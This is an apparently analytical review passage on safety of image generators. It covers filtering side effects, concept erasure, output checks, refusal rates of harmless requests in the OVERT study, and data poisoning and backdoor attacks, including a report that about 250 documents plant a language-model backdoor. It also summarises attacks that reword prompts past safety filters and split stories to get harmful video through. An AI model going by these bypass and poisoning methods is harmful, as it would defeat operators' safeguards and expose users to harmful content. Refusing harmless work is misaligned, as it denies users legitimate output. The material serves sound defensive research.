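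The risk of an unsafe picture can vary widely between prompts. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of their test prompts 16 times each on the fully filtered model, and 15.6 percent of the pictures were unsafe. If every prompt had carried that risk independently on each attempt, 93 percent of the prompts would have produced at least one unsafe picture. Only 43 percent did, and 2 percent produced one every time. Most of these prompts were adversarial, but the risk could well vary in the same way among harmless prompts.

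The average can therefore hide an effect that matters to an attacker. If unsafe training data raised the risk from zero to 50 percent for one harmless prompt in a thousand, the average would rise by 0.05 percentage points, which a test with 1,000 safe prompts can't detect. Friedrich and colleagues call the effect of unsafe data "exclusively adversarial" and invisible to benign users. That fairly describes their results, but it leaves open whether unsafe data helps an attacker who uses only harmless words. They have released their models to researchers, so somebody could test whether the safe prompts from *ART* or *Adversarial Nibbler* succeed more often on the models trained with a larger share of unsafe data, using all seven models.

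### How filtering shifts other associations

A filter also changes associations between concepts that its designers never meant to touch. Let $k$ be the share of all pictures that the filter keeps, $k_A$ and $k_B$ the shares it keeps among pictures of $A$ and of $B$, and $k_{AB}$ the share among pictures with both. Substituting the new frequencies into the formula for PMI gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{new}}(A,B) = \mathrm{PMI}_{\text{old}}(A,B) + \ln\frac{k_{AB}\,k}{k_A\,k_B}$$

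The association stays the same only if the fraction equals 1, which is unlikely for a filter that looks for violence or sex.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data. They were set to catch as much as possible, so most of the removed pictures didn't break OpenAI's rules. To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with and without the filters. The filtered version drew less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered version drew more men than women.

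OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. It suggests that the larger drop for "woman" may have occurred because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may also have been biased.

These reductions are too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. If "man" and "woman" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48 percent of their combined total afterward. Either the filters removed a much larger share of the pictures of female CEOs, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance, perhaps through guidance. The word counts can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show how often "woman" and "CEO" appeared together.

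To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog twice restores the balance. For real data, a classifier estimates whether a picture $x$ comes from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and the weight is

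$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

A picture with an 80 percent probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 4.

OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier to set the weights. A perfect classifier would give every picture the same weight, $k$, the fraction of pictures the filter keeps, because each surviving picture is more common in the filtered collection by the same factor, $1/k$. The balance wouldn't change. A weaker classifier recognises only broad groups, such as pictures of women, and gives more weight to groups that lost many members. These weights shrank the changes in the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to about 1 percent.

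Reweighting can't restore a combination that the filter has removed completely, because it only gives more weight to the pictures that are left. OpenAI wanted this effect for explicit pictures. But if a filter happened to remove nearly all pictures of women at the beach, most of the extra weight would go to pictures of women in other places, and the model would still learn that women are seldom at the beach.

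Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, found similar side effects when they removed pictures of children from two training sets. Pictures generated for the prompt "mother" showed older women. With the training set that contained only pictures with faces, the model also became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most people in playground pictures are children. A more precise filter avoided some of these effects but caused others. The team expects larger training sets to help a model draw playgrounds, but not to remove the shift in how it represents such concepts, because a filter that removes some kinds of mother more often than others skews the remaining pictures in the same way however large the set is.

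### A training rule about a combination

Child-safety organisations recommend this kind of filter for a reason that closely matches Friedrich and colleagues' explanation of the floor. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, advises developers of open models to keep images of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. Its reason is compositional generalization, which means that a model may combine two things that appeared only separately in its training data. Thorn's 2025 progress report, *Safety by Design*, repeats that removing abuse material from training data isn't enough.

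This rule applies to combinations of content. It excludes an ordinary family photograph, which would pass any check of individual pictures, only because of what else the collection contains. It also covers concepts that never share a caption, which a count of co-occurrences would miss. Thorn's remedy is to leave one of the two concepts out of the training data.

To remove pictures of children from training data, a developer has to find them among hundreds of millions of pictures. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors, and the best found 94 percent of the pictures with children, which would leave six million out of every hundred million such pictures in the data. They also tested filtering on a harmless substitute for the forbidden combination. Filtering made the substitute harder to produce but not impossible, and they concluded that current filters offer limited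 protection by themselves. Removing a broader concept works better but limits the model more. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model that OpenAI researchers had trained without pictures of people. It drew no people when asked, which prevents many kinds of harm but also makes a model useless for most purposes.

### Associations planted on purpose

An attacker who can influence the training data can also add an association. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 so that the ordinary prompt "a photo of a cat" produced hateful memes. Twenty training examples were enough for all four memes they tried, and five for some.

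The attack assumes that the attacker fully controls the fine-tuning, as someone who publishes an altered model for download would. In this setting, the poisoned examples don't compete with examples of real cats, because the fine-tuning data contains none.

After training on "cat", the model also generated meme-like pictures for dogs, airplanes and trucks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to conceptual similarity, which they measured by comparing the pictures the original model generated for each prompt. The more similar two concepts were, the more strongly the meme spread between them. Even cats and trucks had a similarity of 60 percent, which they consider high enough to explain the effect.

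The evidence for this explanation comes from only four concepts, and all the prompts began with "a photo of a", so the model may partly have learned to link those words with the meme. But the damage extended beyond that wording. For one meme, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures rose from 40 to 92 on ordinary photo captions. An operator who tests a few neighbouring concepts might therefore notice the tampering, though Wu and colleagues also found ways to reduce the spread.

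Later attacks on image generators use other cues. *REDEditing* (2025) changes a model directly so that a chosen concept produces toxic pictures that still look natural and fit the prompt. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned ControlNets, which are add-ons that let a user guide the layout with a second picture, such as an outline sketch or a pose. A subtle mark in the guiding picture then produced explicit images. No prompt filter could have detected this attack, because the prompt contained no trigger.

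#### How many examples an attacker needs

For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. By contrast, Friedrich and colleagues found that the effect of unsafe pictures depended on their share of the training data, not their number.

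The two findings may both follow from how common the cue is. Suppose an attacker adds $m$ examples that link a cue $c$ with some harmful content, and the clean data contains $n$ harmless examples with the same cue. A model that matched its data would produce the content with probability

$$p(h \mid c) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

If the cue is a phrase that appears only in the poisoned examples, the probability of the attacker's target given the cue is 100 percent, however large the rest of the collection is. If the cue is a word that occurs in a million clean captions, 250 poisoned examples raise that probability to only 0.025 percent. A backdoor with a rare trigger therefore needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, provided the model learns them at all, while changing what the model associates with a common word depends on the share of that word's examples that are poisoned.

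This limits what an attacker can do to an everyday word in a large collection, but a combination of everyday words can be rare, so a modest number of planted examples could determine what a model associates with it. Obtaining those examples may not be expensive. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or 40,000 pictures, would cost about 60 dollars.

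#### Training examples that are harmless one by one

A safety filter could still catch hateful memes or explicit pictures before training, but it is less likely to catch poisoned examples that are each acceptable by themselves. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, demonstrated such an attack with copyrighted pictures. Each poisoned example showed one element of a protected picture in a new setting, with an accurate caption. After fine-tuning on data in which 0.20 percent of the examples were poisoned, Stable Diffusion reassembled the original when a prompt described all the elements. More advanced versions needed fewer training steps because they were better at memorizing and combining parts. The experiment doesn't show that the method would work equally well for violent or sexual content.

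Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, went a step further and changed only how often two features occur together. For features $A$ and $B$, the attack shifts the four possible combinations by an amount $\varepsilon$:

| | With $B$ | Without $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| With $A$ | $+\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Without $A$ | $-\varepsilon$ | $+\varepsilon$ |

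Every row and column adds up to zero, so $A$ and $B$ each remain as common as before. Only their PMI changes.

One experiment altered a set of celebrity photographs to link two features, being male and having high cheekbones. At first, 42 percent of the pictures showed men, 45 percent showed high cheekbones and 13 percent showed both. The researchers replaced pictures with other ordinary portraits until every man had high cheekbones. This raised the share with both features to 42 percent and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) from −0.37 to 0.80, without changing the overall share of either feature. Because the replacements were ordinary portraits, inspecting pictures one at a time could not have revealed the attack.

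The generators learned only part of the planted correlation. In the altered training data, the correlation between the features works out at about 0.94, but in the generated pictures it was 0.44 for one model and 0.16 for the other. Without poisoning, it was slightly negative for both. Errors by the classifiers that labelled the pictures may explain some of the drop. The attack was also large, replacing 58 percent of the training data. In a separate test with another pair of features, the effect was statistically significant only when the attacker controlled more than 10 percent of the data.

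An attacker is unlikely to control a tenth of a web-scale collection. But both features were very common, and a rarer pair might need far fewer examples. The models were small, generated 64-by-64-pixel portraits and took no prompts, so it remains to be tested whether the same method could link a harmless word with unsafe content in a large text-to-image model.

Checking for such an attack requires measuring pairs of features instead of single ones. Mohus and colleagues suggest calculating the association between all labelled pairs and examining the most extreme, preferably by comparing them with those in a small collection that the developer trusts. This requires labels, which most large collections lack, and someone has to decide which associations are suspicious. In a collection of portraits, for example, beards and men would probably be among the most strongly associated pairs even without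 an attack.

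## Checks on meaning, on outputs and inside the model

A model trained on carefully filtered pictures can still combine acceptable parts into a forbidden picture, so operators also check what users request and what the model produces. A prompt check runs before any computing power is used to generate a picture, but it has to predict what the picture will show, whereas an output check can examine the picture itself.

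### From listed words to listed meanings

A blocklist that contains "naked" misses "without any clothes". *Latent Guard* (2024), an early meaning-based filter for image generators, kept the list but changed the comparison. The generator's own text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a small trained network scores how strongly the prompt $p$ expresses each concept $l$ on the list $L$. The filter blocks the prompt if any score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

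$$\max_{l \in L} s(p,l) > \tau$$

The operator no longer has to think of every way to phrase a concept, and can add a new one without retraining the network.

Checking a prompt's meaning helps against paraphrase, but much less against likeness and association, because neither ketchup on a shirt nor a car accident expresses a forbidden concept. If the text encoder has learned a link between the prompt and the forbidden content, the prompt's score may rise a little, but a threshold low enough to catch that rise would also block many ordinary prompts.

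Harmful combinations are an intermediate case. If an operator puts "drug use" on the list, a prompt with a syringe and white powder may score high enough to be blocked, depending on what the encoder and the added network have learned about that pair.

Newer prompt classifiers often don't use a keyword list. They learn from examples of safe and unsafe prompts and return one score for the whole text, so they can in principle learn that two harmless phrases are risky together. But they need training examples of such combinations, and someone has to recognise the danger before labelling an example unsafe.

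### The filter-generator discrepancy

A classifier can also miss a forbidden concept that the generator picks up from the same prompt. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this the filter-generator discrepancy. The filter classifies the prompt's safety, while the generator uses the prompt to guide an image, and they usually use different text encoders. Rewording the prompt can therefore make a concept harder for the filter to recognise while the generator still draws it.

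The team tested this with 150 openly unsafe prompts, 120 of them sexual. An automated method reworded the prompts without access to the target system. Across six combinations of filter and generator, the average attack success rate was 29.2 percent when measured by one image classifier and 33.3 percent when measured by another. Getting past the filter was easier than producing a harmful image. Against one text classifier, 75 percent of the reworded prompts passed, but the first image was harmful for only 19 to 43 percent of all prompts, depending on the generator.

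Using the generator's own encoder in the filter, as *Latent Guard* does, should reduce the discrepancy between encoders. It wouldn't account for what the generator tends to add by association, since the filter would still check only the prompt's meaning.

### Language models as prompt checkers

A large language model can infer what a prompt implies. If a prompt describes a full glass at the edge of a table and then broken glass on the floor, the model can infer that the glass fell. This makes it a much better check than a word list, but SPARK, the attack that uses descriptions of sounds, still succeeded 14 to 27 percent of the time on three video services when GPT-4 filtered the prompts.

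Common knowledge helps only with associations that people share, so a language model would have to learn about the women on wrecked cars from the generator's output.

Even a prompt check that measured the risk of every prompt exactly could only block or allow each one. If a prompt leads to a harmful picture 3 percent of the time, blocking it prevents three harmful pictures and 97 harmless ones out of every hundred, while allowing it lets all hundred through. An accurate output check can stop the three and release the rest. Prompt checks are therefore best suited to requests that nearly always lead to harm, and output checks to prompts only weakly associated with it.

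### What image filters detect

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion works much like *Latent Guard* but checks the picture instead of the prompt. CLIP converts the finished picture into a vector, and the filter compares it with the vectors of a fixed list of concepts. If the picture is too similar to any of them, the user gets a black image. The developers obscured the list, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that the filter targets sexual content and ignores violence and gore. It would therefore let through a bloody accident scene.

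Harmful combinations are even harder to detect, because no single object in the picture is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues tested eight filters on some safe pictures and on pictures from TwoHamsters, their benchmark of such combinations. They report how many harmful pictures each filter caught but not how many safe ones it wrongly flagged, which can be calculated from their other results.

| Filter | What it checks | Harmful combinations caught | Safe controls wrongly flagged (calculated) |
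|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1% | 35% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.9% | 1.2% |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 46.9% | 1.0% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.7% | 1.2% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| nsfw-I | Picture | 0.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 combined | Both | 92.1% | 35% |

Stable Diffusion's filter and nsfw-I detect explicit content, and these pictures contain almost none. The result for LlavaGuard is more surprising, because Zhang and colleagues had also used it to help verify the benchmark. For that task, their prompt listed the concepts in the picture, the harm they might suggest and the group they might target. Without those hints, LlavaGuard missed more than half of the harmful pictures.

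The prompt classifier's 83 percent is also surprising, since the team had selected pairs whose harm doesn't depend on explicit wording. The prompts may still have contained hints. A language model wrote many of them with instructions to bring out the harm through the interaction between the two concepts, and such a description may sound sinister without using a forbidden word. The classifier may also flag many prompts whether or not they are harmful, and the last column suggests that this at least partly explains the result.

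### How many alarms would be correct

The calculation starts with the mix of safe and harmful pictures in the test. The filter nsfw-I had a precision of 100 percent, meaning that every picture it flagged was harmful. It caught 0.60 percent of the harmful pictures, and 8.43 percent of all its verdicts were correct. If $u$ is the share of harmful pictures, then

$$0.0060\,u + (1-u) = 0.0843$$

which gives $u = 92.1$ percent. Out of every 1,000 pictures, 921 were harmful and 79 were safe.

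The combined filter caught 848 of the 921 harmful pictures, or 92.1 percent. Its overall accuracy was 89.94 percent, or 899 correct verdicts out of 1,000, so it must have correctly passed 51 of the 79 safe pictures. It wrongly flagged the other 28, a false alarm rate of 35 percent. Its reported precision of 96.82 percent gives the same number of false alarms.

The mix of pictures closely matches the benchmark's 5,851 harmful and 500 safe combinations, so the 35 percent probably represents about 177 of 500 controls, which would give it a margin of error of about 4 points. The rates near 1 percent would each come from only three to six pictures, so they are much less precise relative to their size.

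The combined filter's precision looks high only because nearly every picture in the test was harmful. An operator would face a very different mix. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that would produce a harmful combination, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of safe requests that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

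If 1 percent of 100,000 requests were harmful combinations, the combined filter would block 921 of the 1,000 harmful requests and about 35,000 of the 99,000 safe ones. Only 2.6 percent of the requests it blocked would be harmful. Q16 alone would block 529 harmful requests and only about 1,200 safe ones, so 31 percent of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by $r/f$, which is about 2.4 for the prompt classifier and about 45 for Q16. An alarm from the prompt classifier is therefore weak evidence of harm. An operator could use it to select requests for a closer check, but not to block users.

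Adding Q16 to the prompt classifier still helped. Q16 caught 53 percent of the harmful pictures the classifier had missed and added almost no false alarms. It caught the same share of harmful pictures overall, so the two filters seem to make their mistakes independently. Zhang and colleagues list the pair as a multimodal check, but it only combines two separate results. None of the eight filters examined the prompt and the picture together.

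The test also left out the large multimodal language models of 2026. In Lv and colleagues' experiment on sets of pictures, Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same detection and false-alarm rates as the combined filter, although the two were tested on different material. GPT-5.4 detected fewer harmful sets but raised far fewer false alarms, which suggests an operator can find a better balance between detections and false alarms.

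### The cost of blocking too much

The number of false alarms matters more as a service grows. People were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools by November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that scale, a check that wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless pictures would block about 40 million a week.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured it with requests that sound risky but aren't, such as a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 refused this request, while Google's Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it. The collection has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories and 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. A language model wrote the prompts and checked that they were harmless. People then reviewed samples of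 the prompts it had passed and found that more than 92 percent in each category were harmless.

For two kinds of harmless request that touch on privacy, the refusal rates were:

| Service | Privacy of individuals | Public privacy |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 7.5% | 22.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 36.0% | 17.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 14.5% | 3.0% |

The first two rows show the same image model with different safeguards. An API lets other programs send requests to a model directly. Over-refusal can evidently come from the surrounding system, which an operator can change without retraining the model.

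Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than this, because the team kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused in eight attempts. These services also date from 2025 or earlier.

Services that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Stable Diffusion 3.5 hardly ever refused a harmless prompt, but its only protection was an image filter of the kind that ignores violence. Cheng and colleagues describe this pattern as a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. That is true for a given classifier, because lowering the threshold catches more harm and causes more false alarms. But a correlation across a handful of products doesn't show that a better classifier couldn't improve both.

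The study also provides little evidence about what operators gain from blocking indirect requests. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that seem safe but exploit visual likeness, and their harmful prompts make their requests openly. A service could do well on these prompts and still draw a harmful combination whenever someone asked for one.

Rewriting a prompt is a milder alternative to refusing it. In the team's tests, rewriting reduced refusals but often changed what the user had asked for. An operator could also use rewriting against learned associations, for instance by adding ordinary details to an accident scene so that the model has less to fill in. Users would probably notice such changes, since the rewrites in the tests often altered the meaning.

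### Training a detector on known combinations

If filters miss harmful combinations because they have never been trained on any, more training should help. Zhang and colleagues trained two of the weaker image filters on TwoHamsters in two ways. In one version, training and testing used different pictures of the same 51 pairs. In the other, half of the pairs appeared only in the test. The share of harmful pictures that each detector caught was:

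| Detector | Before training | After training, known pairs | After training, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5% | 90.6% | 68.3% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7% | 84.9% | 69.9% |

Between two thirds and three quarters of the improvement carried over to new pairs, though the team emphasises the drop. The detectors seem to have learned something more general than a list of pairs. They may, for instance, have learned which settings or arrangements make two objects look sinister together.

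They may also have become quicker to flag everything. Zhang and colleagues give an F1 score for each result, which combines recall $R$ (the share of harmful pictures caught) with precision $P$. With both $R$ and F1 known, precision is

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

MultiHeaded's F1 scores of 77.49 and 57.65 percent imply that about 68 percent of its alarms were correct on known pairs and 50 percent on new ones. Before training, the figure was 99.8 percent.

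The test after training evidently contained many more safe pictures than the earlier one. With 921 harmful pictures in every 1,000, a detector that caught 90.6 percent of them would have a precision of 91 percent even if it also flagged every safe picture. Precision and F1 before and after training therefore aren't comparable, though recall is.

If the second test had the same mix as the whole benchmark, about two safe prompts for each harmful one, MultiHeaded wrongly flagged about 22 percent of safe pictures on known pairs and 34 percent on new ones. PerspectiveVision would have wrongly flagged about 6 percent on known pairs. Although the mix is a guess, these estimates suggest that PerspectiveVision is the better starting point despite its slightly lower recall.

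New pairs from the same benchmark are also an easy test of generalization, because the same team chose all the pairs and FLUX.1 produced the harmful pictures used to test the filters. An offensive new meme might not resemble any of the training pairs.

### Erasing concepts from the model

Concept erasure avoids the need to recognise a harmful prompt or picture, because the model should no longer be able to draw the content. It is well suited to associations that lead the model to add something forbidden. If a model can't draw a naked body, a harmless word can't lead it to draw one. Replacing the text encoder with one retrained for safety, as in the SafeCLIP experiments, has a similar advantage.

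When the harm comes from a combination of concepts, though, the developer has to keep both concepts. Removing syringes from a model would prevent the drug scene but also every illustration of a vaccination. *Erasing Concept Combinations* (Nie et al.) therefore proposes COGFD, a method meant to separate two concepts without removing either.

Zhang and colleagues tested COGFD and eight other methods on Stable Diffusion XL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. The table shows results for the original model and four of the methods. As before, the conditional defence rate counts only pictures that show both concepts. The last three columns show how often the model drew what a prompt asked for.

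| Version | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Single concepts drawn | Safe combinations drawn | Other harmful pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 6.2% | 95.9% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| COGFD | 37.6% | 11.8% | 95.4% | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| ESD | 39.9% | 14.9% | 93.3% | 88.6% | 71.9% |
| KSCU | 44.6% | 13.1% | 91.3% | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| RECE | 32.4% | 6.9% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 67.0% |

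ESD had the highest conditional defence rate of all nine, at 14.9 percent. But this measure is less suitable here than for comparing ordinary models, because it excludes cases where an erased model fails to draw the two concepts together, which are the cases where the erasure has worked. A perfect method would leave no pictures with both concepts to count. The plain defence rate is fairer. It rose from 23 percent to at most 45 percent, so more than half of the prompts still led to a harmful picture even with the best method.

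The team also concludes that erasure seriously damages unrelated concepts, because the last column fell by 10 to 22 points across the nine methods. That column is an odd measure of damage because, by the team's own definition, its prompts ask for other harmful pairs from the benchmark, and an operator would probably not mind if the model drew fewer of those. The drop does show that erasure affects concepts it didn't target, and these concepts are harmless individually. But COGFD left single concepts and safe combinations almost unchanged, so some methods may have little effect on ordinary users. RECE did much more damage and gave less protection than the other three.

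COGFD therefore worked as designed, but only weakly. Most of the nine methods were developed for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the team ran them with default settings, so better results may be possible on newer models. A more basic limit is that a developer has to name each combination before erasing it.

### What companies say they deploy

OpenAI has moved from classifiers towards language models for checking prompts. In April 2026, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described text classifiers that checked each request before generation. By September, OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Images 2.5 listed policy checks by a language model instead. OpenAI also trained the multimodal monitor, which checks inputs and finished pictures, to consider the intent behind a prompt. To detect malicious edits, it added a joint analysis of uploaded pictures and text, which is necessary when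 one part of a harmful combination is in the picture and the other is in the text.

The April card reports how well the layers worked on prompts designed to break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before generating an image.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
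| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one of them | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The checks' apparent decline in thinking mode is misleading because OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. This removed many violations before they reached either check, and the remaining ones were presumably harder to catch. The share of bad images that got through was about the same.

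The card doesn't report results for indirect prompts separately, but its figures allow an estimate. In standard mode, 156 of the 685 violating images came from requests that the prompt check had missed. The image check caught 129 of these, or 83 percent. In thinking mode, it caught 184 of 242, or 76 percent. Across both modes, the image check therefore caught about four in five violating images from prompts that had looked acceptable.

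That group includes paraphrase and likeness as well as association, and only violations that OpenAI's automated grader detected. If the grader missed a harmful combination because each object in it was acceptable on its own, the picture counted as safe.

An outside test suggests this could matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues sent 510 requests for harmful combinations to GPT-image-2, apparently the API version of the same model. The service returned a picture with the harmful combination in 84 percent of cases. It produced pictures with both concepts for 88 percent of the requests, so it refused at most about 12 percent. The API may have weaker safeguards than ChatGPT, and the judge may have labeled too many pictures harmful. OpenAI's policy may also permit some of the combinations, since it doesn't ban every insulting or suggestive picture. But the system let through 0.9 percent in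 its developer's test and 84 percent in this one, so the result clearly depends on the kind of request tested.

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports that 1.09 percent of the adversarial prompts given to GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two new models, led to an unsafe image that reached the user. The figure for the older product was 1.64 percent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For sexual prompts, the model produced something safe only 10.4 percent of the time, and the checks blocked nearly all the rest. For hateful prompts, 87.7 percent of the images were safe before any check, and 0.36 percent were unsafe and reached the user.

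That last result contrasts with TwoHamsters, where Zhang and colleagues found hate and harassment among the hardest categories for image models because the harm depends on cultural meaning rather than a visible object. OpenAI's prompts may have asked for hateful content more openly, and its grader may have missed subtle cases.

Neither image card gives a false alarm rate, so the share of violations caught is hard to interpret. A system that blocked every request would catch 100 percent. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator, reports both how much unsafe content the output checks blocked and how much harmless content they let through.

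| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

At these rates, if 1 percent of all clips contained forbidden violence, about 24 percent of the alarms for violence would be correct. The share of correct alarms could be higher in practice, because testers wrote the prompts for the harmless test clips to challenge the system. An ordinary video of a dog is much less likely to set off a false alarm.

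A persistent attacker can get through even when most attempts are blocked. If each attempt had an independent 4.9 percent chance of getting a violent clip through, someone who made 15 attempts would have a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can learn from each failure. The attack that splits a story into scenes succeeded on 68.6 percent of requests to Sora 2 within 15 attempts.

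The Sora 2 safeguards scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. When the harm is partly in a sound without words, these checks may have to rely on the picture. OpenAI also mentions tuning its blocklists after outside testers tried to break the system, so it was still using word lists in September 2025, alongside a monitor that can reason about video.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in outside tests of two other companies' image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It concludes that such models are relatively well protected in regulated categories of visual content but remain brittle when a prompt is adversarial or ambiguous.

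Live video makes output checks harder, because the user sees each frame as the model produces it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system designed for this by Runway, a company that makes video generators. The system checks the user's input, then sends frames from the stream to a classifier that responds in under half a second and stops the stream if it finds a problem. A final check examines the complete video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be harmful in context. If only the final check detects the harm, it can prevent the video from spreading, but the user has already watched it.

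## Whether a safety rule can be written over associations

A blocklist is easy to apply because anyone can see whether a prompt contains a forbidden word. Learned associations are harder to forbid. "Car accident" is an acceptable prompt, and most pictures of car accidents are acceptable too, but the model sometimes adds something harmful. A rule against such harm has to cover something other than single words, and there are four candidates.

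| The rule covers | Who can check it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concepts | Anyone who has the list | Combinations that nobody listed, and harmless uses of those on the list |
| The probability that a prompt leads to harm | Anyone who can generate thousands of samples | Any change to the model |
| The model's internal state | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the model | Harm that the model doesn't represent |
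| The finished output | Anyone who sees it | Disputed meaning and missing context |

### Listing combinations

The 21,718 words that Qu and Xie kept from the captions of LAION-400M make about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion groups of three. These numbers are too low because they leave out rarer words, including rare slang. A list of pairs wouldn't be enough, because a combination such as "syringe", "white" and "powder" has three words.

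A language model could still judge every pair. At a hundredth of a cent per judgment, the pairs would cost about $24,000 and the groups of three about $170 million. Errors would be harder to deal with than the price. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a thousand, it would add more than 200,000 harmless pairs to the blocklist. Even a correct entry would block the nurse's powdered medicine along with the drug scene.

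The list would also go out of date as new memes appear, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider these risks hard to list in advance. One new concept adds 21,718 pairs and 236 million groups of three.

A policy can avoid most of this counting by combining categories. If two categories have 100 members each, one sentence covers 10,000 pairs. Meta already has rules of this kind for Facebook and Instagram, though they apply to what people post, not to model output. Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy prohibits certain veiled threats only if they show both a threat signal and a contextual signal. A threat signal could be a reference to a historical act of violence, or a hint that the writer knows where the target lives. The contextual signal could be that the target has reported the post, that the target is a child, or that local experts consider violence imminent.

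Much of that context lies outside the post, so a filter that reads only the post can't apply the rule. Meta explains in *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* that it removes such statements only on escalation, when it has additional context.

Another of Meta's definitions comes closer to a rule over associations. It defines implicit sexual solicitation as contact details, or an invitation to get in touch, together with a sexually suggestive element. That element can be an emoji that people commonly use in a sexual sense. The emoji's picture is harmless, and its sexual meaning comes entirely from what people have learned to associate with it.

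Broad categories can easily cover too much. According to The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026), Meta's internal rules now treat the word "antifa" as a potential violation when it appears with a "content-level threat signal", such as a picture of a weapon, military language or a reference to a historic war. Applied as written, the rule could restrict a post that compares the Second World War with today's antifascist movement. Meta's public report mentions the rule but doesn't explain the signals, so outsiders can't check whether the company applies the rule correctly.

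### Limiting the probability of harm

A rule over outcomes needs no list and no explanation of why a prompt is dangerous. It blocks a prompt $c$ on a model $M$ if

$$p(h \mid c, M) > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk. This rule would cover the women on wrecked cars, and also cues that are dangerous only together. The difficulty is measuring the probability.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent and an operator generates $n$ pictures without finding a harmful one. If the true rate were 0.1 percent or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most $0.999^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower, the operator needs

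$$0.999^n < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

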